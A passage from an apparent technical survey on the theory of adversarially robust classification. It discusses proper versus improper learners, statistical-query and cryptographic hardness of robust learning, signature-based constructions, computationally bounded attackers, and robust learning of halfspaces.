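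Hanneke and Shaeiri themselves suggest that binomial bagging may be a form of overparameterization that combines several models instead of enlarging one. They relate it to the law of robustness and to a 2025 result by Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss that ensembles of overparameterized random-feature models are equivalent to single wider models. But they caution that "no formal equivalence follows" from these connections.

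A majority vote of neural networks can be written as a single wide network by placing the networks side by side and adding a unit that computes the majority. But bagging trains each network on its own subsample, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights of a wide network together on the same data. The theorems therefore do not show that a wide network trained in the usual way gains the robustness of a vote.

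They also do not prove that the output must be large. Montasser's lower bound is on the number of calls to RERM, so a learner could in principle make thousands of calls and still return a small predictor. On the class where every proper learner fails, a constant classifier is enough. These results show conclusively that a learner may have to output a predictor outside the target class, but they are much weaker evidence that it then needs a larger model.

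It is also unclear whether the statistical obstacle matters for neural networks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper robust learning differ for any particular network architecture. Some suggestive evidence comes from robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers robust loss on the training data but raises robust error on fresh data. The statistical view predicts this for a learner that picks one classifier by its robust training error. But Li and colleagues explain a similar gap by the much larger networks that robustness on fresh data can require, so robust overfitting does not decide between the two views. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing this more directly by combining adversarially trained networks through binomial bagging and seeing whether robust overfitting declines.

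### Leaving the class without a larger model

A slightly easier version of the problem can be solved by a predictor outside the class that takes no extra bits to describe. In tolerant robust learning, the adversary can move an input by up to r, but the learner's error only has to match what the best classifier in the class achieves against a stronger adversary, with radius (1 + γ)r. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a two-step learner for the realizable case. The learner runs RERM once with the larger radius, then labels each input z by taking the majority of the chosen classifier's labels over a ball of radius γr around z.

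In the six-point example, this smoothing removes every error. Classifier 10 gives label 0 only to the isolated inputs 30.10 and 40.10, and almost every other input nearby has label 1. The smoothed classifier is outside the target class, but the learner can describe it by naming the class member it smoothed, so its model size is no greater than that of the class.

The number of examples is linear in the VC dimension, the input dimension and log(1/γ), up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's vote needs no tolerance, and its number of examples does not depend on the input dimension or γ, but it makes more calls to RERM and produces a larger model. The smoothing step is also necessary. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance and with Euclidean balls as perturbation sets.

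### When one member can replace the vote

In some classes the learner can convert the vote back into a single member. For example, the majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is their median, which belongs to the class. With thresholds at 2, 5 and 9, the vote is the same classifier as the threshold at 5.

The projection number, which Bousquet and colleagues introduced for ordinary learning, measures how far a class has this property. It is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from the class (with repeats allowed), some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority at every input where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with that majority. For thresholds, k is 2. When k is larger, a single member is guaranteed to match the majority only where the collection is closer to unanimous.

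If the projection number is finite, proper robust learning is possible for every perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that in the realizable setting it takes at most on the order of

(k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The proof uses the same leave-one-out test, applied to the single member that replaces the vote. If this member is wrong at some altered input z_i, then at least a fraction 1/k of the classifiers trained without example i must be wrong there too. Otherwise nearly all of them would agree on the correct label, and the member would have to agree with them. The counting argument then goes through with 1/k in place of one half, and the bound on the number of failures rises from 60d to the order of k·d·log k.

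The class that defeats every proper learner has an infinite projection number. When all the classifiers built for one large group of points vote, at most one disagrees with the majority at each relevant altered input, so for any k a large enough group meets the near-unanimity condition. The vote labels all these inputs 1, but every member of the class labels at least one of them 0, so no member can replace the vote. An infinite projection number does not rule out proper learning for every perturbation map, since proper learning is still possible when U(x) contains only x.

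A finite projection number guarantees that the target class has a suitable member, but a learner may not be able to find it quickly. Hanneke and Shaeiri assume a rule for choosing this member and do not bound its running time. A learner with limited computing time might therefore have to keep the vote, even when it has enough data to learn a classifier from the target class.

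## The pessimistic view: robust tasks that no efficient learner solves with any class

A larger output class helps an efficient learner only if the learner can find a good classifier in it. For some tasks, a small robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing, whatever output class it uses.

### Four explanations for fragile classifiers

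In 2018 all known training methods produced classifiers that small perturbations could fool. Bubeck and colleagues considered the four explanations mentioned earlier: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Bubeck and colleagues thought the first explanation unlikely for images, because people recognize objects reliably despite small changes. The best evidence for the second explanation was a task by Schmidt and colleagues with two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, where d is the number of input coordinates throughout this section. One example is enough for ordinary learning on this task, while robust learning needs on the order of √d. Bubeck and colleagues replied that the task involves only about 2^d possible distributions, so by the finite-class bound the number of examples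 never has to exceed the order of d. Their main result supports the third explanation.

A few months later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added a case missing from the list, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Suppose inputs with label 0 are random n-bit strings and those with label 1 are outputs of a pseudorandom generator with an n/2-bit seed. The outputs are so rare among all strings that searching through every seed classifies robustly, but any efficient classifier would break the generator.

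### Learning from averages alone

Bubeck and colleagues used Michael Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model to prove that the third explanation is possible. An SQ learner chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of h over examples with each of the two labels, with an error of up to τ. For example, h could be 1 when the third coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The learner never sees individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries, so 100 queries with τ = 0.01 correspond to roughly a million examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit the model.

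Lower bounds in this model don't depend on unproven assumptions, because they only count queries. The learner can do unlimited computation between queries and return a classifier of any size.

An SQ lower bound alone cannot show that no efficient learner solves a task, because some fast algorithms don't work from averages. For example, an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries to learn the inner-product rule on which Garg and colleagues built their task, but Gaussian elimination learns it quickly from individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues argue that their own task is unlikely to have such an algorithm. The only known problems with exponential SQ hardness and a polynomial-time algorithm involve linear equations over finite fields, and their task uses real numbers.

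### A task hidden in a subspace

The construction starts with two distributions on the line that have the same low moments but never take nearby values. Let A be −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Let B be 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. Every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B.

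Bubeck and colleagues generalize this with the zeros of consecutive Hermite polynomials. The resulting distributions match a Gaussian in the first m moments, while the gap between their values shrinks only as 1/√m. A little added Gaussian noise makes the densities smooth. The task then takes three steps to build:

1. Choose a secret k-dimensional subspace from a list of exponentially many that are nearly orthogonal to each other.
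2. For an input with label 0, draw its k coordinates within the subspace from A. For label 1, draw them from B. In all other directions, draw from a standard Gaussian.
3. Add one more coordinate that is 0 for label 0 and a small number ρ for label 1.

Ordinary classification is easy because a linear classifier can determine the label from the extra coordinate. An adversary who can move the input by more than ρ can erase that information, so a robust classifier has to use the subspace. Anyone who knows the subspace can check whether most of the k coordinates lie near values of A or values of B. Typical inputs with different labels differ by at least the gap in 80% of these coordinates, so their distance is of order √(k/m).

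An SQ learner cannot find the subspace quickly. A query helps only if its average differs by more than τ from the average under a standard Gaussian. Because the subspaces are nearly orthogonal and the low moments match, the distributions for two different subspaces are almost uncorrelated apart from their shared resemblance to a Gaussian. A single function h can therefore detect only a tiny fraction of the subspaces. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if the data were Gaussian, so each query rules out very few subspaces.

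The theorem holds for all sufficiently small ρ and γ, where γ controls the trade-off between the radius and the precision of the queries:

- Nearly all inputs have length at most of order √d.
- A classifier exists that is robust to perturbations of length of order √(1/γ), with robust error at most 2^(−d^Ω(γ)). On the order of d examples are enough to learn one with robust error 0.01.
- A learner can find an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time.
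- For any radius above ρ, an SQ learner needs at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to reach robust error 0.01, even with precision 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

(Ω(·) means "at least a constant times".) This precision is finer than any polynomial number of examples could provide, which makes the lower bound stronger. However, the robustness is modest because the radius is a constant. Bubeck and colleagues can increase it only to nearly √(log d), by settling for coarser queries. With a million coordinates, √d is 1,000 and √(ln d) is about 3.7.

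### Hardness from cryptography

A lower bound against all efficient algorithms needs an assumption. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two secret primes. At each step it chooses the root that is itself a square modulo N, and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0.

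Inputs with label 1 consist of a seed and the generator's output, and inputs with label 0 are random strings. An extra bit reveals the label, as the extra coordinate did before. Someone who knows the two primes can recompute the output from the seed and check whether it matches the rest of the string. No efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of string apart without the primes if squares modulo N are hard to distinguish from certain non-squares, which is the quadratic residuosity assumption.

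Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that a few flipped bits can spoil the comparison in this task. The efficient classifier can handle them only by trying every possible set of flips, and five flips in a 1,000-bit string already allow about 8 trillion sets. A classifier that tolerates many more flips exists, but nobody knows how to run one efficiently.

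Their remedy uses an error-correcting code and assumes only that one-way functions exist. One-way functions yield pseudorandom functions F_k, whose output bits look random to anyone without the key k. An input with label 0 is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of (x, F_k(x)), and one with label 1 is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − F_k(x)). Once the adversary overwrites the first bit, a classifier has to decode the rest and compute F_k(x). This is easy for a classifier that has the key, even if the adversary changes an eighth of the string, but an efficient learner without the key cannot do it.

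The other construction has no planted label bit. Label 0 marks the codewords of a secret linear code, and label 1 marks the same codewords with every bit flipped. From clean examples, a learner can learn enough about the code to classify new strings and even generate them. An adversary who adds random errors turns classification into the hard problem of learning parity with noise.

Gourdeau and colleagues showed that an even weaker assumption is enough. Their construction starts with any class that is hard to PAC learn, repeats every input bit 2k + 1 times and appends the label. With k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 1110001111. An adversary with k flips can corrupt the label bit but cannot change the majority in any block of repeated bits. An efficient robust learner for the new task could therefore be used to learn the original class efficiently.

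| Task | Assumption | Changes that a known efficient classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | None, but covers only SQ learners | A constant distance |
| Blum–Blum–Shub | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number of bits |
| Pseudorandom function | One-way functions | An eighth of the bits |
| Secret linear code | Learning parity with noise | About √M of M bits |
| Repeated bits | Some class is hard to PAC learn | k bits |

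### Where a larger model stops helping

Garg and colleagues mention hard tasks of this kind but do not study them, because they want to explain why models are large when learning succeeds. One could say that an efficient learner needs infinitely many parameters for such tasks.

In the task of Garg and colleagues, an efficient learner can store long strings in place of the short secret that it cannot find. In the pseudorandom-function task, the only obvious substitute for the key is a table of F_k(x) for every x. Filling that table takes exponentially many examples, so no output of polynomial size helps.

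RERM must also be intractable on such tasks for any class that has modest VC dimension and contains a robust classifier. This follows from Montasser's bagging theorem, because the dual VC dimension is at most M when inputs have M bits.

The two views also predict different experimental results. If no efficient learner can solve a task robustly, robust accuracy should stay near chance however large the model is. If the only obstacle is that the small model is hard to find, accuracy should rise once the model is large enough. In practice, larger networks are usually more robust. The pessimistic view cannot explain this trend, which motivates the computational view. At most, it could explain why robust accuracy stops improving before it reaches human levels.

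### Would a hard natural task yield cryptography?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a win-win result. It applies to tasks that have an efficient robust classifier but for which a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner.

1. Apply the attack to inputs with label 0 and, separately, to inputs with label 1.
2. The two resulting distributions are far apart, because the robust classifier distinguishes them.
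3. No efficient algorithm that learns from samples can distinguish them, since it would then be a successful learner.
4. By a known theorem, efficiently samplable distributions with these two properties yield a one-way function.

So either robust learning is feasible or the task provides new cryptography. Under further conditions, it also provides a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification did so. They suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier probably also have an efficient learner that nobody has found yet, which is the fourth explanation on the list.

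This argument from plausibility rests on the strong assumption that the same attack works against every learner, whereas the usual attacks on neural networks are tailored to each network's weights. A task on which every efficiently trained network has different weak points could be hard to learn robustly without yielding any cryptography.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to attackers who may send any inputs that look like ordinary data and defenders who may reject suspicious ones. Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has a defence, a watermark (hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner identify it) or a transferable attack, which fools all defenders with comparable resources. A transferable attack again implies two distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish. They caution that these distributions may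 not yield a pseudorandom generator, because sampling from them requires access to the task's data. The same difficulty arises for photographs, which come from cameras rather than a short program.

### How much this says about natural data

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether robust learning is computationally hard for natural distributions. Their theorem concerns a family of distributions designed to be hard, and researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

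The planted label is the most obviously artificial feature, but natural data may contain something similar. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the data's variation. Networks could still classify the projections accurately, but a small perturbation can erase such features. Robust classifiers therefore cannot rely on them, and it remains open whether the remaining problem is computationally hard or only needs more data.

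Prach and Lampert favour the second explanation on the list, a shortage of data. They analyzed a version of the cube task described earlier, in which one faint coordinate reveals an otherwise arbitrary label. With 60,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep every learner's average robust accuracy below 51%, while a linear classifier has perfect ordinary accuracy. This is consistent with the finite-class bound, because there are 2^(2^22) possible labelling rules, a number whose logarithm is in the millions. It is also consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's finding that robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare ordinary and robust learning of the same class, whereas the linear shortcut belongs to a much simpler class than the robust rule.

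In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robust performance. Networks built for robustness could also fit the training data robustly, so their robustness failures appeared on new images. These results weaken the case for a computational barrier but do not rule one out, because a large network can memorize its training set even when a simpler rule exists that no efficient learner can find.

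*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) shows that the barrier can almost disappear when the inputs are Gaussian. The paper compares the learner with all classifiers for which, at every distance r, an input falls within r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr. For a chosen r, the algorithm finds a classifier whose ordinary error is within ε of the lowest in this class, and an input falls within r of its decision boundary with probability at most a constant times Kr. When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d^(K²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which matches the SQ lower bound for learning the same class without any robustness requirement.

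The algorithm fits a polynomial and thresholds it to get a classifier. Finding the worst perturbation for a polynomial is NP-hard in general, so Lange and colleagues add a variable a and require the polynomial Q(x, a) to increase with a at least as fast as it can change with x. If this holds exactly, Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) are lower and upper bounds on the prediction everywhere within r of x, so the learner doesn't have to search for the worst perturbation. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the polynomial.

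The output can be far larger than the classifier it competes with. A ball in 100 dimensions takes 101 numbers to describe, while a general polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables has about 5 × 10^13 coefficients. Lange and colleagues do not prove that the output must be this large, and some of the classes they consider, such as intersections of halfspaces, also have proper learners.

The running time is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but with K = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The Gaussian assumption is also essential. Lange and colleagues note that for arbitrary distributions, learning the full class can require exponentially many examples. This can happen when the inputs are the codewords of an error-correcting code, which are far enough apart that every labelling of them is robust.

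## Does the size needed depend on the attacker's computing power?

Robust error assumes an attacker with unlimited computing time, who finds a damaging input in U(x) whenever one exists. Garg and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker requirement, that any polynomial-time attack must rarely fool the classifier. This attacker knows the model, the original input and its label, and can draw fresh examples from the distribution.

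If robustness needs a large model only under the stricter definition, which allows attackers unlimited computing power, the extra size adds no protection against real attackers. For the task with two long secret strings, however, the lower bound on model size holds even against efficient attackers. The same paper contains a second task, for which a large model is unnecessary if the attacker is efficient.

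### Signed inputs

The second task uses digital signatures. A signature scheme generates a secret signing key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid. An efficient algorithm that has the verification key and one signed message has only a negligible chance of finding a valid signature for a different message. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one passes the check. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, so they need no new assumption.

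Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used digital signatures to protect classifiers. They start from any task and any accurate classifier h that small input changes can fool. To each input x, they add a short signature of x and the matching verification key, both encoded with an error-correcting code. Each example has its own keys, so the learner needs only the examples. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input.

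To fool this classifier, an efficient attacker would have to forge a signature for an altered x or substitute a different key, and the code makes the substitution require too many changes. The error under attack therefore exceeds the ordinary error of h by at most a negligible amount, even if the attacker can change a constant fraction of the input. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs only the few changes that fool h, plus enough to rewrite the short signature.

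Some classifiers cannot reject inputs; a car, for example, has to respond to a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. A second construction in the 2019 paper always returns a label. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0 because it cannot change enough of the input to spoil every copy. A single valid signature would turn a 0 into a 1, but only an attacker with unlimited computing power can find one. The classifier's error is therefore negligible against efficient attackers and at least 1/2 against unlimited ones.

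### Two copies of the label

The 2019 results do not concern model size. To make size matter, Garg and colleagues added a second copy of the label, which a classifier can read only if it has learned a long secret string.

The label b is a random bit, and the secret s is a string of α random bits that stays the same for all examples. Each input has five parts:

- a string u, which selects n positions in s
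- a random string v of n bits
- a fresh verification key
- a codeword that encodes b together with its signature
- the masked label b + ⟨v, s_u⟩ modulo 2, where s_u consists of the selected bits of s

Error-correcting codes protect every part except the fourth against all the changes the attacker may make. The fourth part is a Reed–Solomon codeword with n symbols and a rate R below 1/4. The attacker may change up to (1 − √R)n of these symbols, which is more than half.

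Ordinary decoding can correct at most (1 − R)n/2 errors, so it fails under that many changes. A list decoder instead returns every message whose codeword is within a given distance of the corrupted one. In 1998, Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan showed how to do this efficiently for Reed–Solomon codes with up to a fraction 1 − √R of errors, while keeping the list at most polynomially long. For R = 0.2, ordinary decoding tolerates 40% errors and list decoding about 55%.

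A classifier can then find the label without having learned anything:

1. Decode the verification key.
2. Apply the list decoder to the fourth part, which gives a list of possible labels with their signatures.
3. Check each signature and return the label of a valid pair.

### One input under two attacks

In a small example with arithmetic modulo 13, the signature is a single number. A label b with signature σ stands for the line b + σt, and the codeword lists the line's values at t = 1 to 10. The rate is 0.2, so the attacker may change five symbols. Suppose the label is 1, its valid signature is 3, and the valid signature for label 0 is 9. Both attackers below replace the symbols in the even positions.

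| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: label 1, signature 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Label 0, valid signature 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Label 0, invalid signature 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| After the unlimited attack | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
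| After the efficient attack | 4 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

The efficient attacker cannot find the signature 9 and tries 6 instead. The list decoder looks for lines that match at least five symbols and returns (1, 3) and (0, 6). The corrupted codeword is closer to the false message, (0, 6), which matches six symbols because the two lines cross at t = 9. A decoder that chose the nearest codeword would answer 0, but the classifier correctly answers 1 because the signature 6 fails the check.

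The unlimited attacker finds 9 by trying every signature. With only 13 possibilities anyone could do this, but real signatures are much longer. The list now contains (1, 3) and (0, 9). Each matches five symbols and has a valid signature, so the classifier has to guess.

A model that contains s can still recover the true label from the masked label. Suppose there are only four selected positions, v is 1011, the selected bits of s are 0110, and the true label is 1. The inner product of v and the selected bits is 1, so the masked label is 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. The model computes the same inner product and adds it to the masked label, which gives back 1. Without s, a masked label of 0 is equally consistent with a true label of 0 or 1.

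### Zero bits or at least half of s

Theorem 28 states that the classifier without learned parameters has negligible error against every efficient attacker with this budget. The learner needs no training examples and always returns the same program, so the model size is zero.

The proof shows that a successful attack would break the signature scheme. The original label and signature are always on the list, because the attacker's changes stay within the list decoder's radius. The classifier can therefore be wrong only if the list also contains a valid signature for the opposite label. A forger who receives a verification key and a signed label b could build the rest of the input, run the attack on it, apply the list decoder and pick out the valid signature for 1 − b. Every step is efficient, so the attack can succeed with at most negligible probability. The classifier contains no secrets,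 so the attacker gains nothing from knowing how it works.

No learner with models of at most α/2 bits can achieve robust error below 1/3 against attackers with unlimited computing power (Theorem 29). The attacker forges a signature for 1 − b, encodes it, and copies a random half of the new codeword's symbols into the original. The result is an even mixture of the two codewords that doesn't reveal which one was the original. Only the masked label could still reveal b, but a model of α/2 bits leaves so much of s unknown that the mask looks random, by the same min-entropy argument as in the earlier task.

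A model of α bits is enough, because it can store s. An efficient learner can find such a model by Gaussian elimination, as in the earlier task. If α is 10,000, the necessary model size is zero against efficient attackers and between 5,000 and 10,000 bits against unlimited ones, though the theorems are asymptotic and may not hold exactly at a fixed size.

Unlike the lower bounds for the earlier task, Theorem 29 needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even for learners with unlimited time and data. The string s is truly random, so it has no short description. Any fixed set of 2^(α/2) classifiers contains a robust one for only a tiny fraction of the possible strings s. This is the situation the representational view describes, but the size requirement disappears when the attacker is efficient.

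The reduction in size comes from coding theory. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues had built cryptographic codes that allow unique decoding up to the same error rate, 1 − √R, if the source of the errors has limited computing power.

### Would a limited attacker be weaker on natural data?

Experiments on neural networks can only use attacks that are feasible to run, so if small networks have lower robust accuracy in these experiments, the explanation must hold for efficient attackers. Theorem 29 cannot provide that explanation, but the lower bound for the earlier task could in principle, because its attack takes little computation.

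Natural data also lack the signatures that the second task depends on. Whoever signs a label must already know it, so the classifier only has to read a certified answer. The 2019 construction that signs the input instead of the label is more practical, since a device could sign an image without knowing what it shows. However, its classifier can only reject an altered input, whereas robust learning as defined here requires labeling it correctly. Garg and colleagues left open whether limits on the attacker's computing power help with natural problems such as image classification. They were hopeful because there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input, which could make a damaging one hard to find.

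They also proved that any such benefit requires computationally hard problems to exist. Suppose an efficient algorithm can generate the examples, and some efficient learner returns classifiers that unlimited attackers fool noticeably more often than efficient attackers do. For such a classifier and a fresh example, the claim "some permitted alteration fools this classifier" can be written as a logical formula whose solutions are the successful attacks. Many of these formulas therefore have solutions that efficient algorithms miss. Combining many of them produces formulas that almost always have a solution, although efficient algorithms almost never find it. Limits on the attacker can therefore help on a natural task only if finding adversarial examples for that task is a hard problem of this kind.

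For some simple distributions, limiting the attacker to polynomial time does not prevent successful attacks. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) studies inputs with n independent coordinates and measures an attack by the number of coordinates it changes. Let T be any set of inputs with probability at least ε, such as those that a classifier labels 1. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that moves a random input into T with probability at least 1 − δ by changing on the order of √(n·ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates. The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order and decides whether to change each one by estimating how it affects the chance of ending up in T. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 300 changes, up to a constant factor.

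In general, an unlimited attacker can do better by at most a constant factor, so limits on the attacker's computing power help the defender little here. The weaker first version of this result, in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), needed a much larger set T. Neither version contradicts Theorem 28, because a signature makes the coordinates of an input depend on each other.

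Attacks are also easy to find on networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to change the sign of the output. For inputs of dimension d, the step is about 1/√d times the length of the input, or 4% for d = 784. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. Training could in principle make attacks harder to find, so these theorems do not show that attacks are easy to find on trained networks.

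### A law of robustness for efficient attackers

The law of robustness, including the version for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues, concerns whether nearby inputs with different outputs exist, not whether an attacker can find them. There appears to be no known counterpart for efficient attackers, which would show that a polynomial-time attack succeeds against any model that fits noisy labels with far fewer than nd parameters.

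The attacks just described do not provide one, because they also work against large models. The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues works against classifiers of every size, and the gradient step succeeds even on very wide random networks.

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) studies an attacker who can query the classifier but does not know its training data. If the decision boundary varies enough from one training set to another, as measured by a form of entropy, the attacker needs many queries to locate it. A learner that can produce only a few different classifiers cannot have a highly variable boundary, which suggests that model size may matter. But the theorem shows only that variability protects a classifier, and a classifier without it might be safe for other reasons.

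Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give explicit bounds on both sides' computing power in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. In their setting, the attacker may submit any input and the defender may flag suspicious ones. They prove that every classification task that circuits of size about √S can learn has an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both.

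They also construct a task with many valid answers per input, relying on several cryptographic assumptions. On this task, an efficient attack defeats every fixed model that runs with much less than √S computation, even if training used on the order of S. A defender who spends about √S computation after seeing the input can resist the attack. This is a kind of size requirement against computationally limited attackers, but it applies to the computation needed to run a model rather than its number of parameters, since a program with few parameters can run for a long time.

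## Do larger classes speed up robust learning of halfspaces?

Garg and colleagues built a learning task specifically to prove that efficient learners for it need large outputs. Halfspaces are a more natural test. A halfspace labels an input by comparing a weighted sum of its coordinates with a cut-off, as a single artificial neuron does, and takes about d numbers to store in d dimensions. If the computational view applies here, a learner that may return a larger classifier should be faster than one that must return a halfspace.

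### Robustness as a margin

A halfspace with its threshold at zero assigns x the label h(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩), either +1 or −1, for some weight vector w. The adversary may move x by a distance of up to γ, measured in an L_p norm. This is ordinary distance for p = 2 and the largest change to any coordinate for p = ∞.

A halfspace with w = (0.6, 0.8) gives the input x = (0.5, 0.1), whose label is +1, a score ⟨w, x⟩ of 0.38. An L2 adversary with γ = 0.3 lowers the score most by moving x directly opposite to w, to (0.32, −0.14). The score falls by 0.3 to 0.08, so the prediction stays +1. An L∞ adversary with the same γ can lower both coordinates by 0.3, which moves x to (0.2, −0.2). The score there is −0.04, so the prediction becomes −1.

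In general, the adversary can lower the score by γ times the L_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If we rescale w to make this norm 1, the halfspace is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when the margin, y⟨w, x⟩, is greater than γ, ignoring ties. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, use this equivalence to turn robust learning of halfspaces into the older problem of learning them with a margin. They assume that all inputs have L_p norm at most 1, which gives γ a fixed scale.

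### When a perfectly robust halfspace exists

In the realizable setting, proper robust learning is already efficient. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for L∞ perturbations in 2019. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, extended this to a very broad range of perturbation sets. Their algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which narrows down the region that can contain a solution:

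1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a robust weight vector, and test the vector w at its centre.
2. For each training example (x, y), look for an altered input z in U(x) that w labels wrongly. If no example has one, return w.
3. Otherwise, every robust weight vector w′ satisfies y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, but w does not. Discard the part of the ellipsoid that violates this condition, which is at least half of it. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

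In the example above, the altered input (0.2, −0.2) rules out every weight vector whose second weight is at least as large as its first. The vector (1, 0) remains, and it is robust at x because the adversary can lower its score only from 0.5 to 0.2.

The method works because the robust weight vectors form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also robust. It takes on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write the numbers involved. With d = 784 and b = 32, that is about 20 million rounds, up to a constant factor.

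Step 2 requires a search through U(x), which may be infinite. For L_p balls, a formula gives the worst alteration. For other sets, the learner needs a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from U(x). U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace that is correct on all of U(x) is also correct on every weighted average of its points. The oracle is close to necessary, because without at least an approximate one, a learner cannot efficiently compute even the robust error of a given halfspace.

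The statistical obstacle to proper learning also doesn't arise for the usual perturbation sets. If U(x) is the same symmetric convex shape around every x, the robust error sets of halfspaces have VC dimension at most d + 1, so RERM succeeds with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. For L_p perturbations, Montasser and colleagues also give an efficient proper learner when each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability below one half. A learner doesn't need a larger class in any of these cases.

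### Quadratic boundaries

Halfspaces are easy to learn robustly partly because the worst alteration is easy to find. A degree-2 threshold function labels an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. It is a halfspace over the monomials of degree at most 2 (in two dimensions, 1, x1, x2, x1², x1x2 and x2²), so ordinary learning in the realizable setting is still efficient. But finding the worst L∞ alteration now requires minimizing or maximizing a quadratic over a cube, which is NP-hard.

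The difficulty already appears in Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex i gets a coordinate z_i equal to γ or −γ, and the quadratic is the sum of −z_i·z_j over all edges. An edge adds γ² if its ends have opposite signs and subtracts γ² otherwise, so the signs that maximize the quadratic give the best split.

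Awasthi and colleagues proved that proper robust learning of degree-2 threshold functions under L∞ perturbations is intractable unless NP = RP, even in the realizable setting. This fairly natural class is easy to learn without an adversary. The theorem leaves open whether a robust learner could be fast if it output hypotheses from a larger class, as is possible for three-term formulas in standard learning.

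### When no halfspace is perfect

Agnostic learning of halfspaces is much harder, and for arbitrary distributions it is NP-hard even without an adversary. The 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relaxes the goal in two ways. As in tolerant robust learning, the learner is tested against perturbations of radius (1 − ν)γ, while the best halfspace is tested at the full radius γ. The learner may also make slightly more errors, up to (1 + δ)·OPT + ε, where OPT is the best halfspace's robust error. Typical choices are ν = δ = 0.1.

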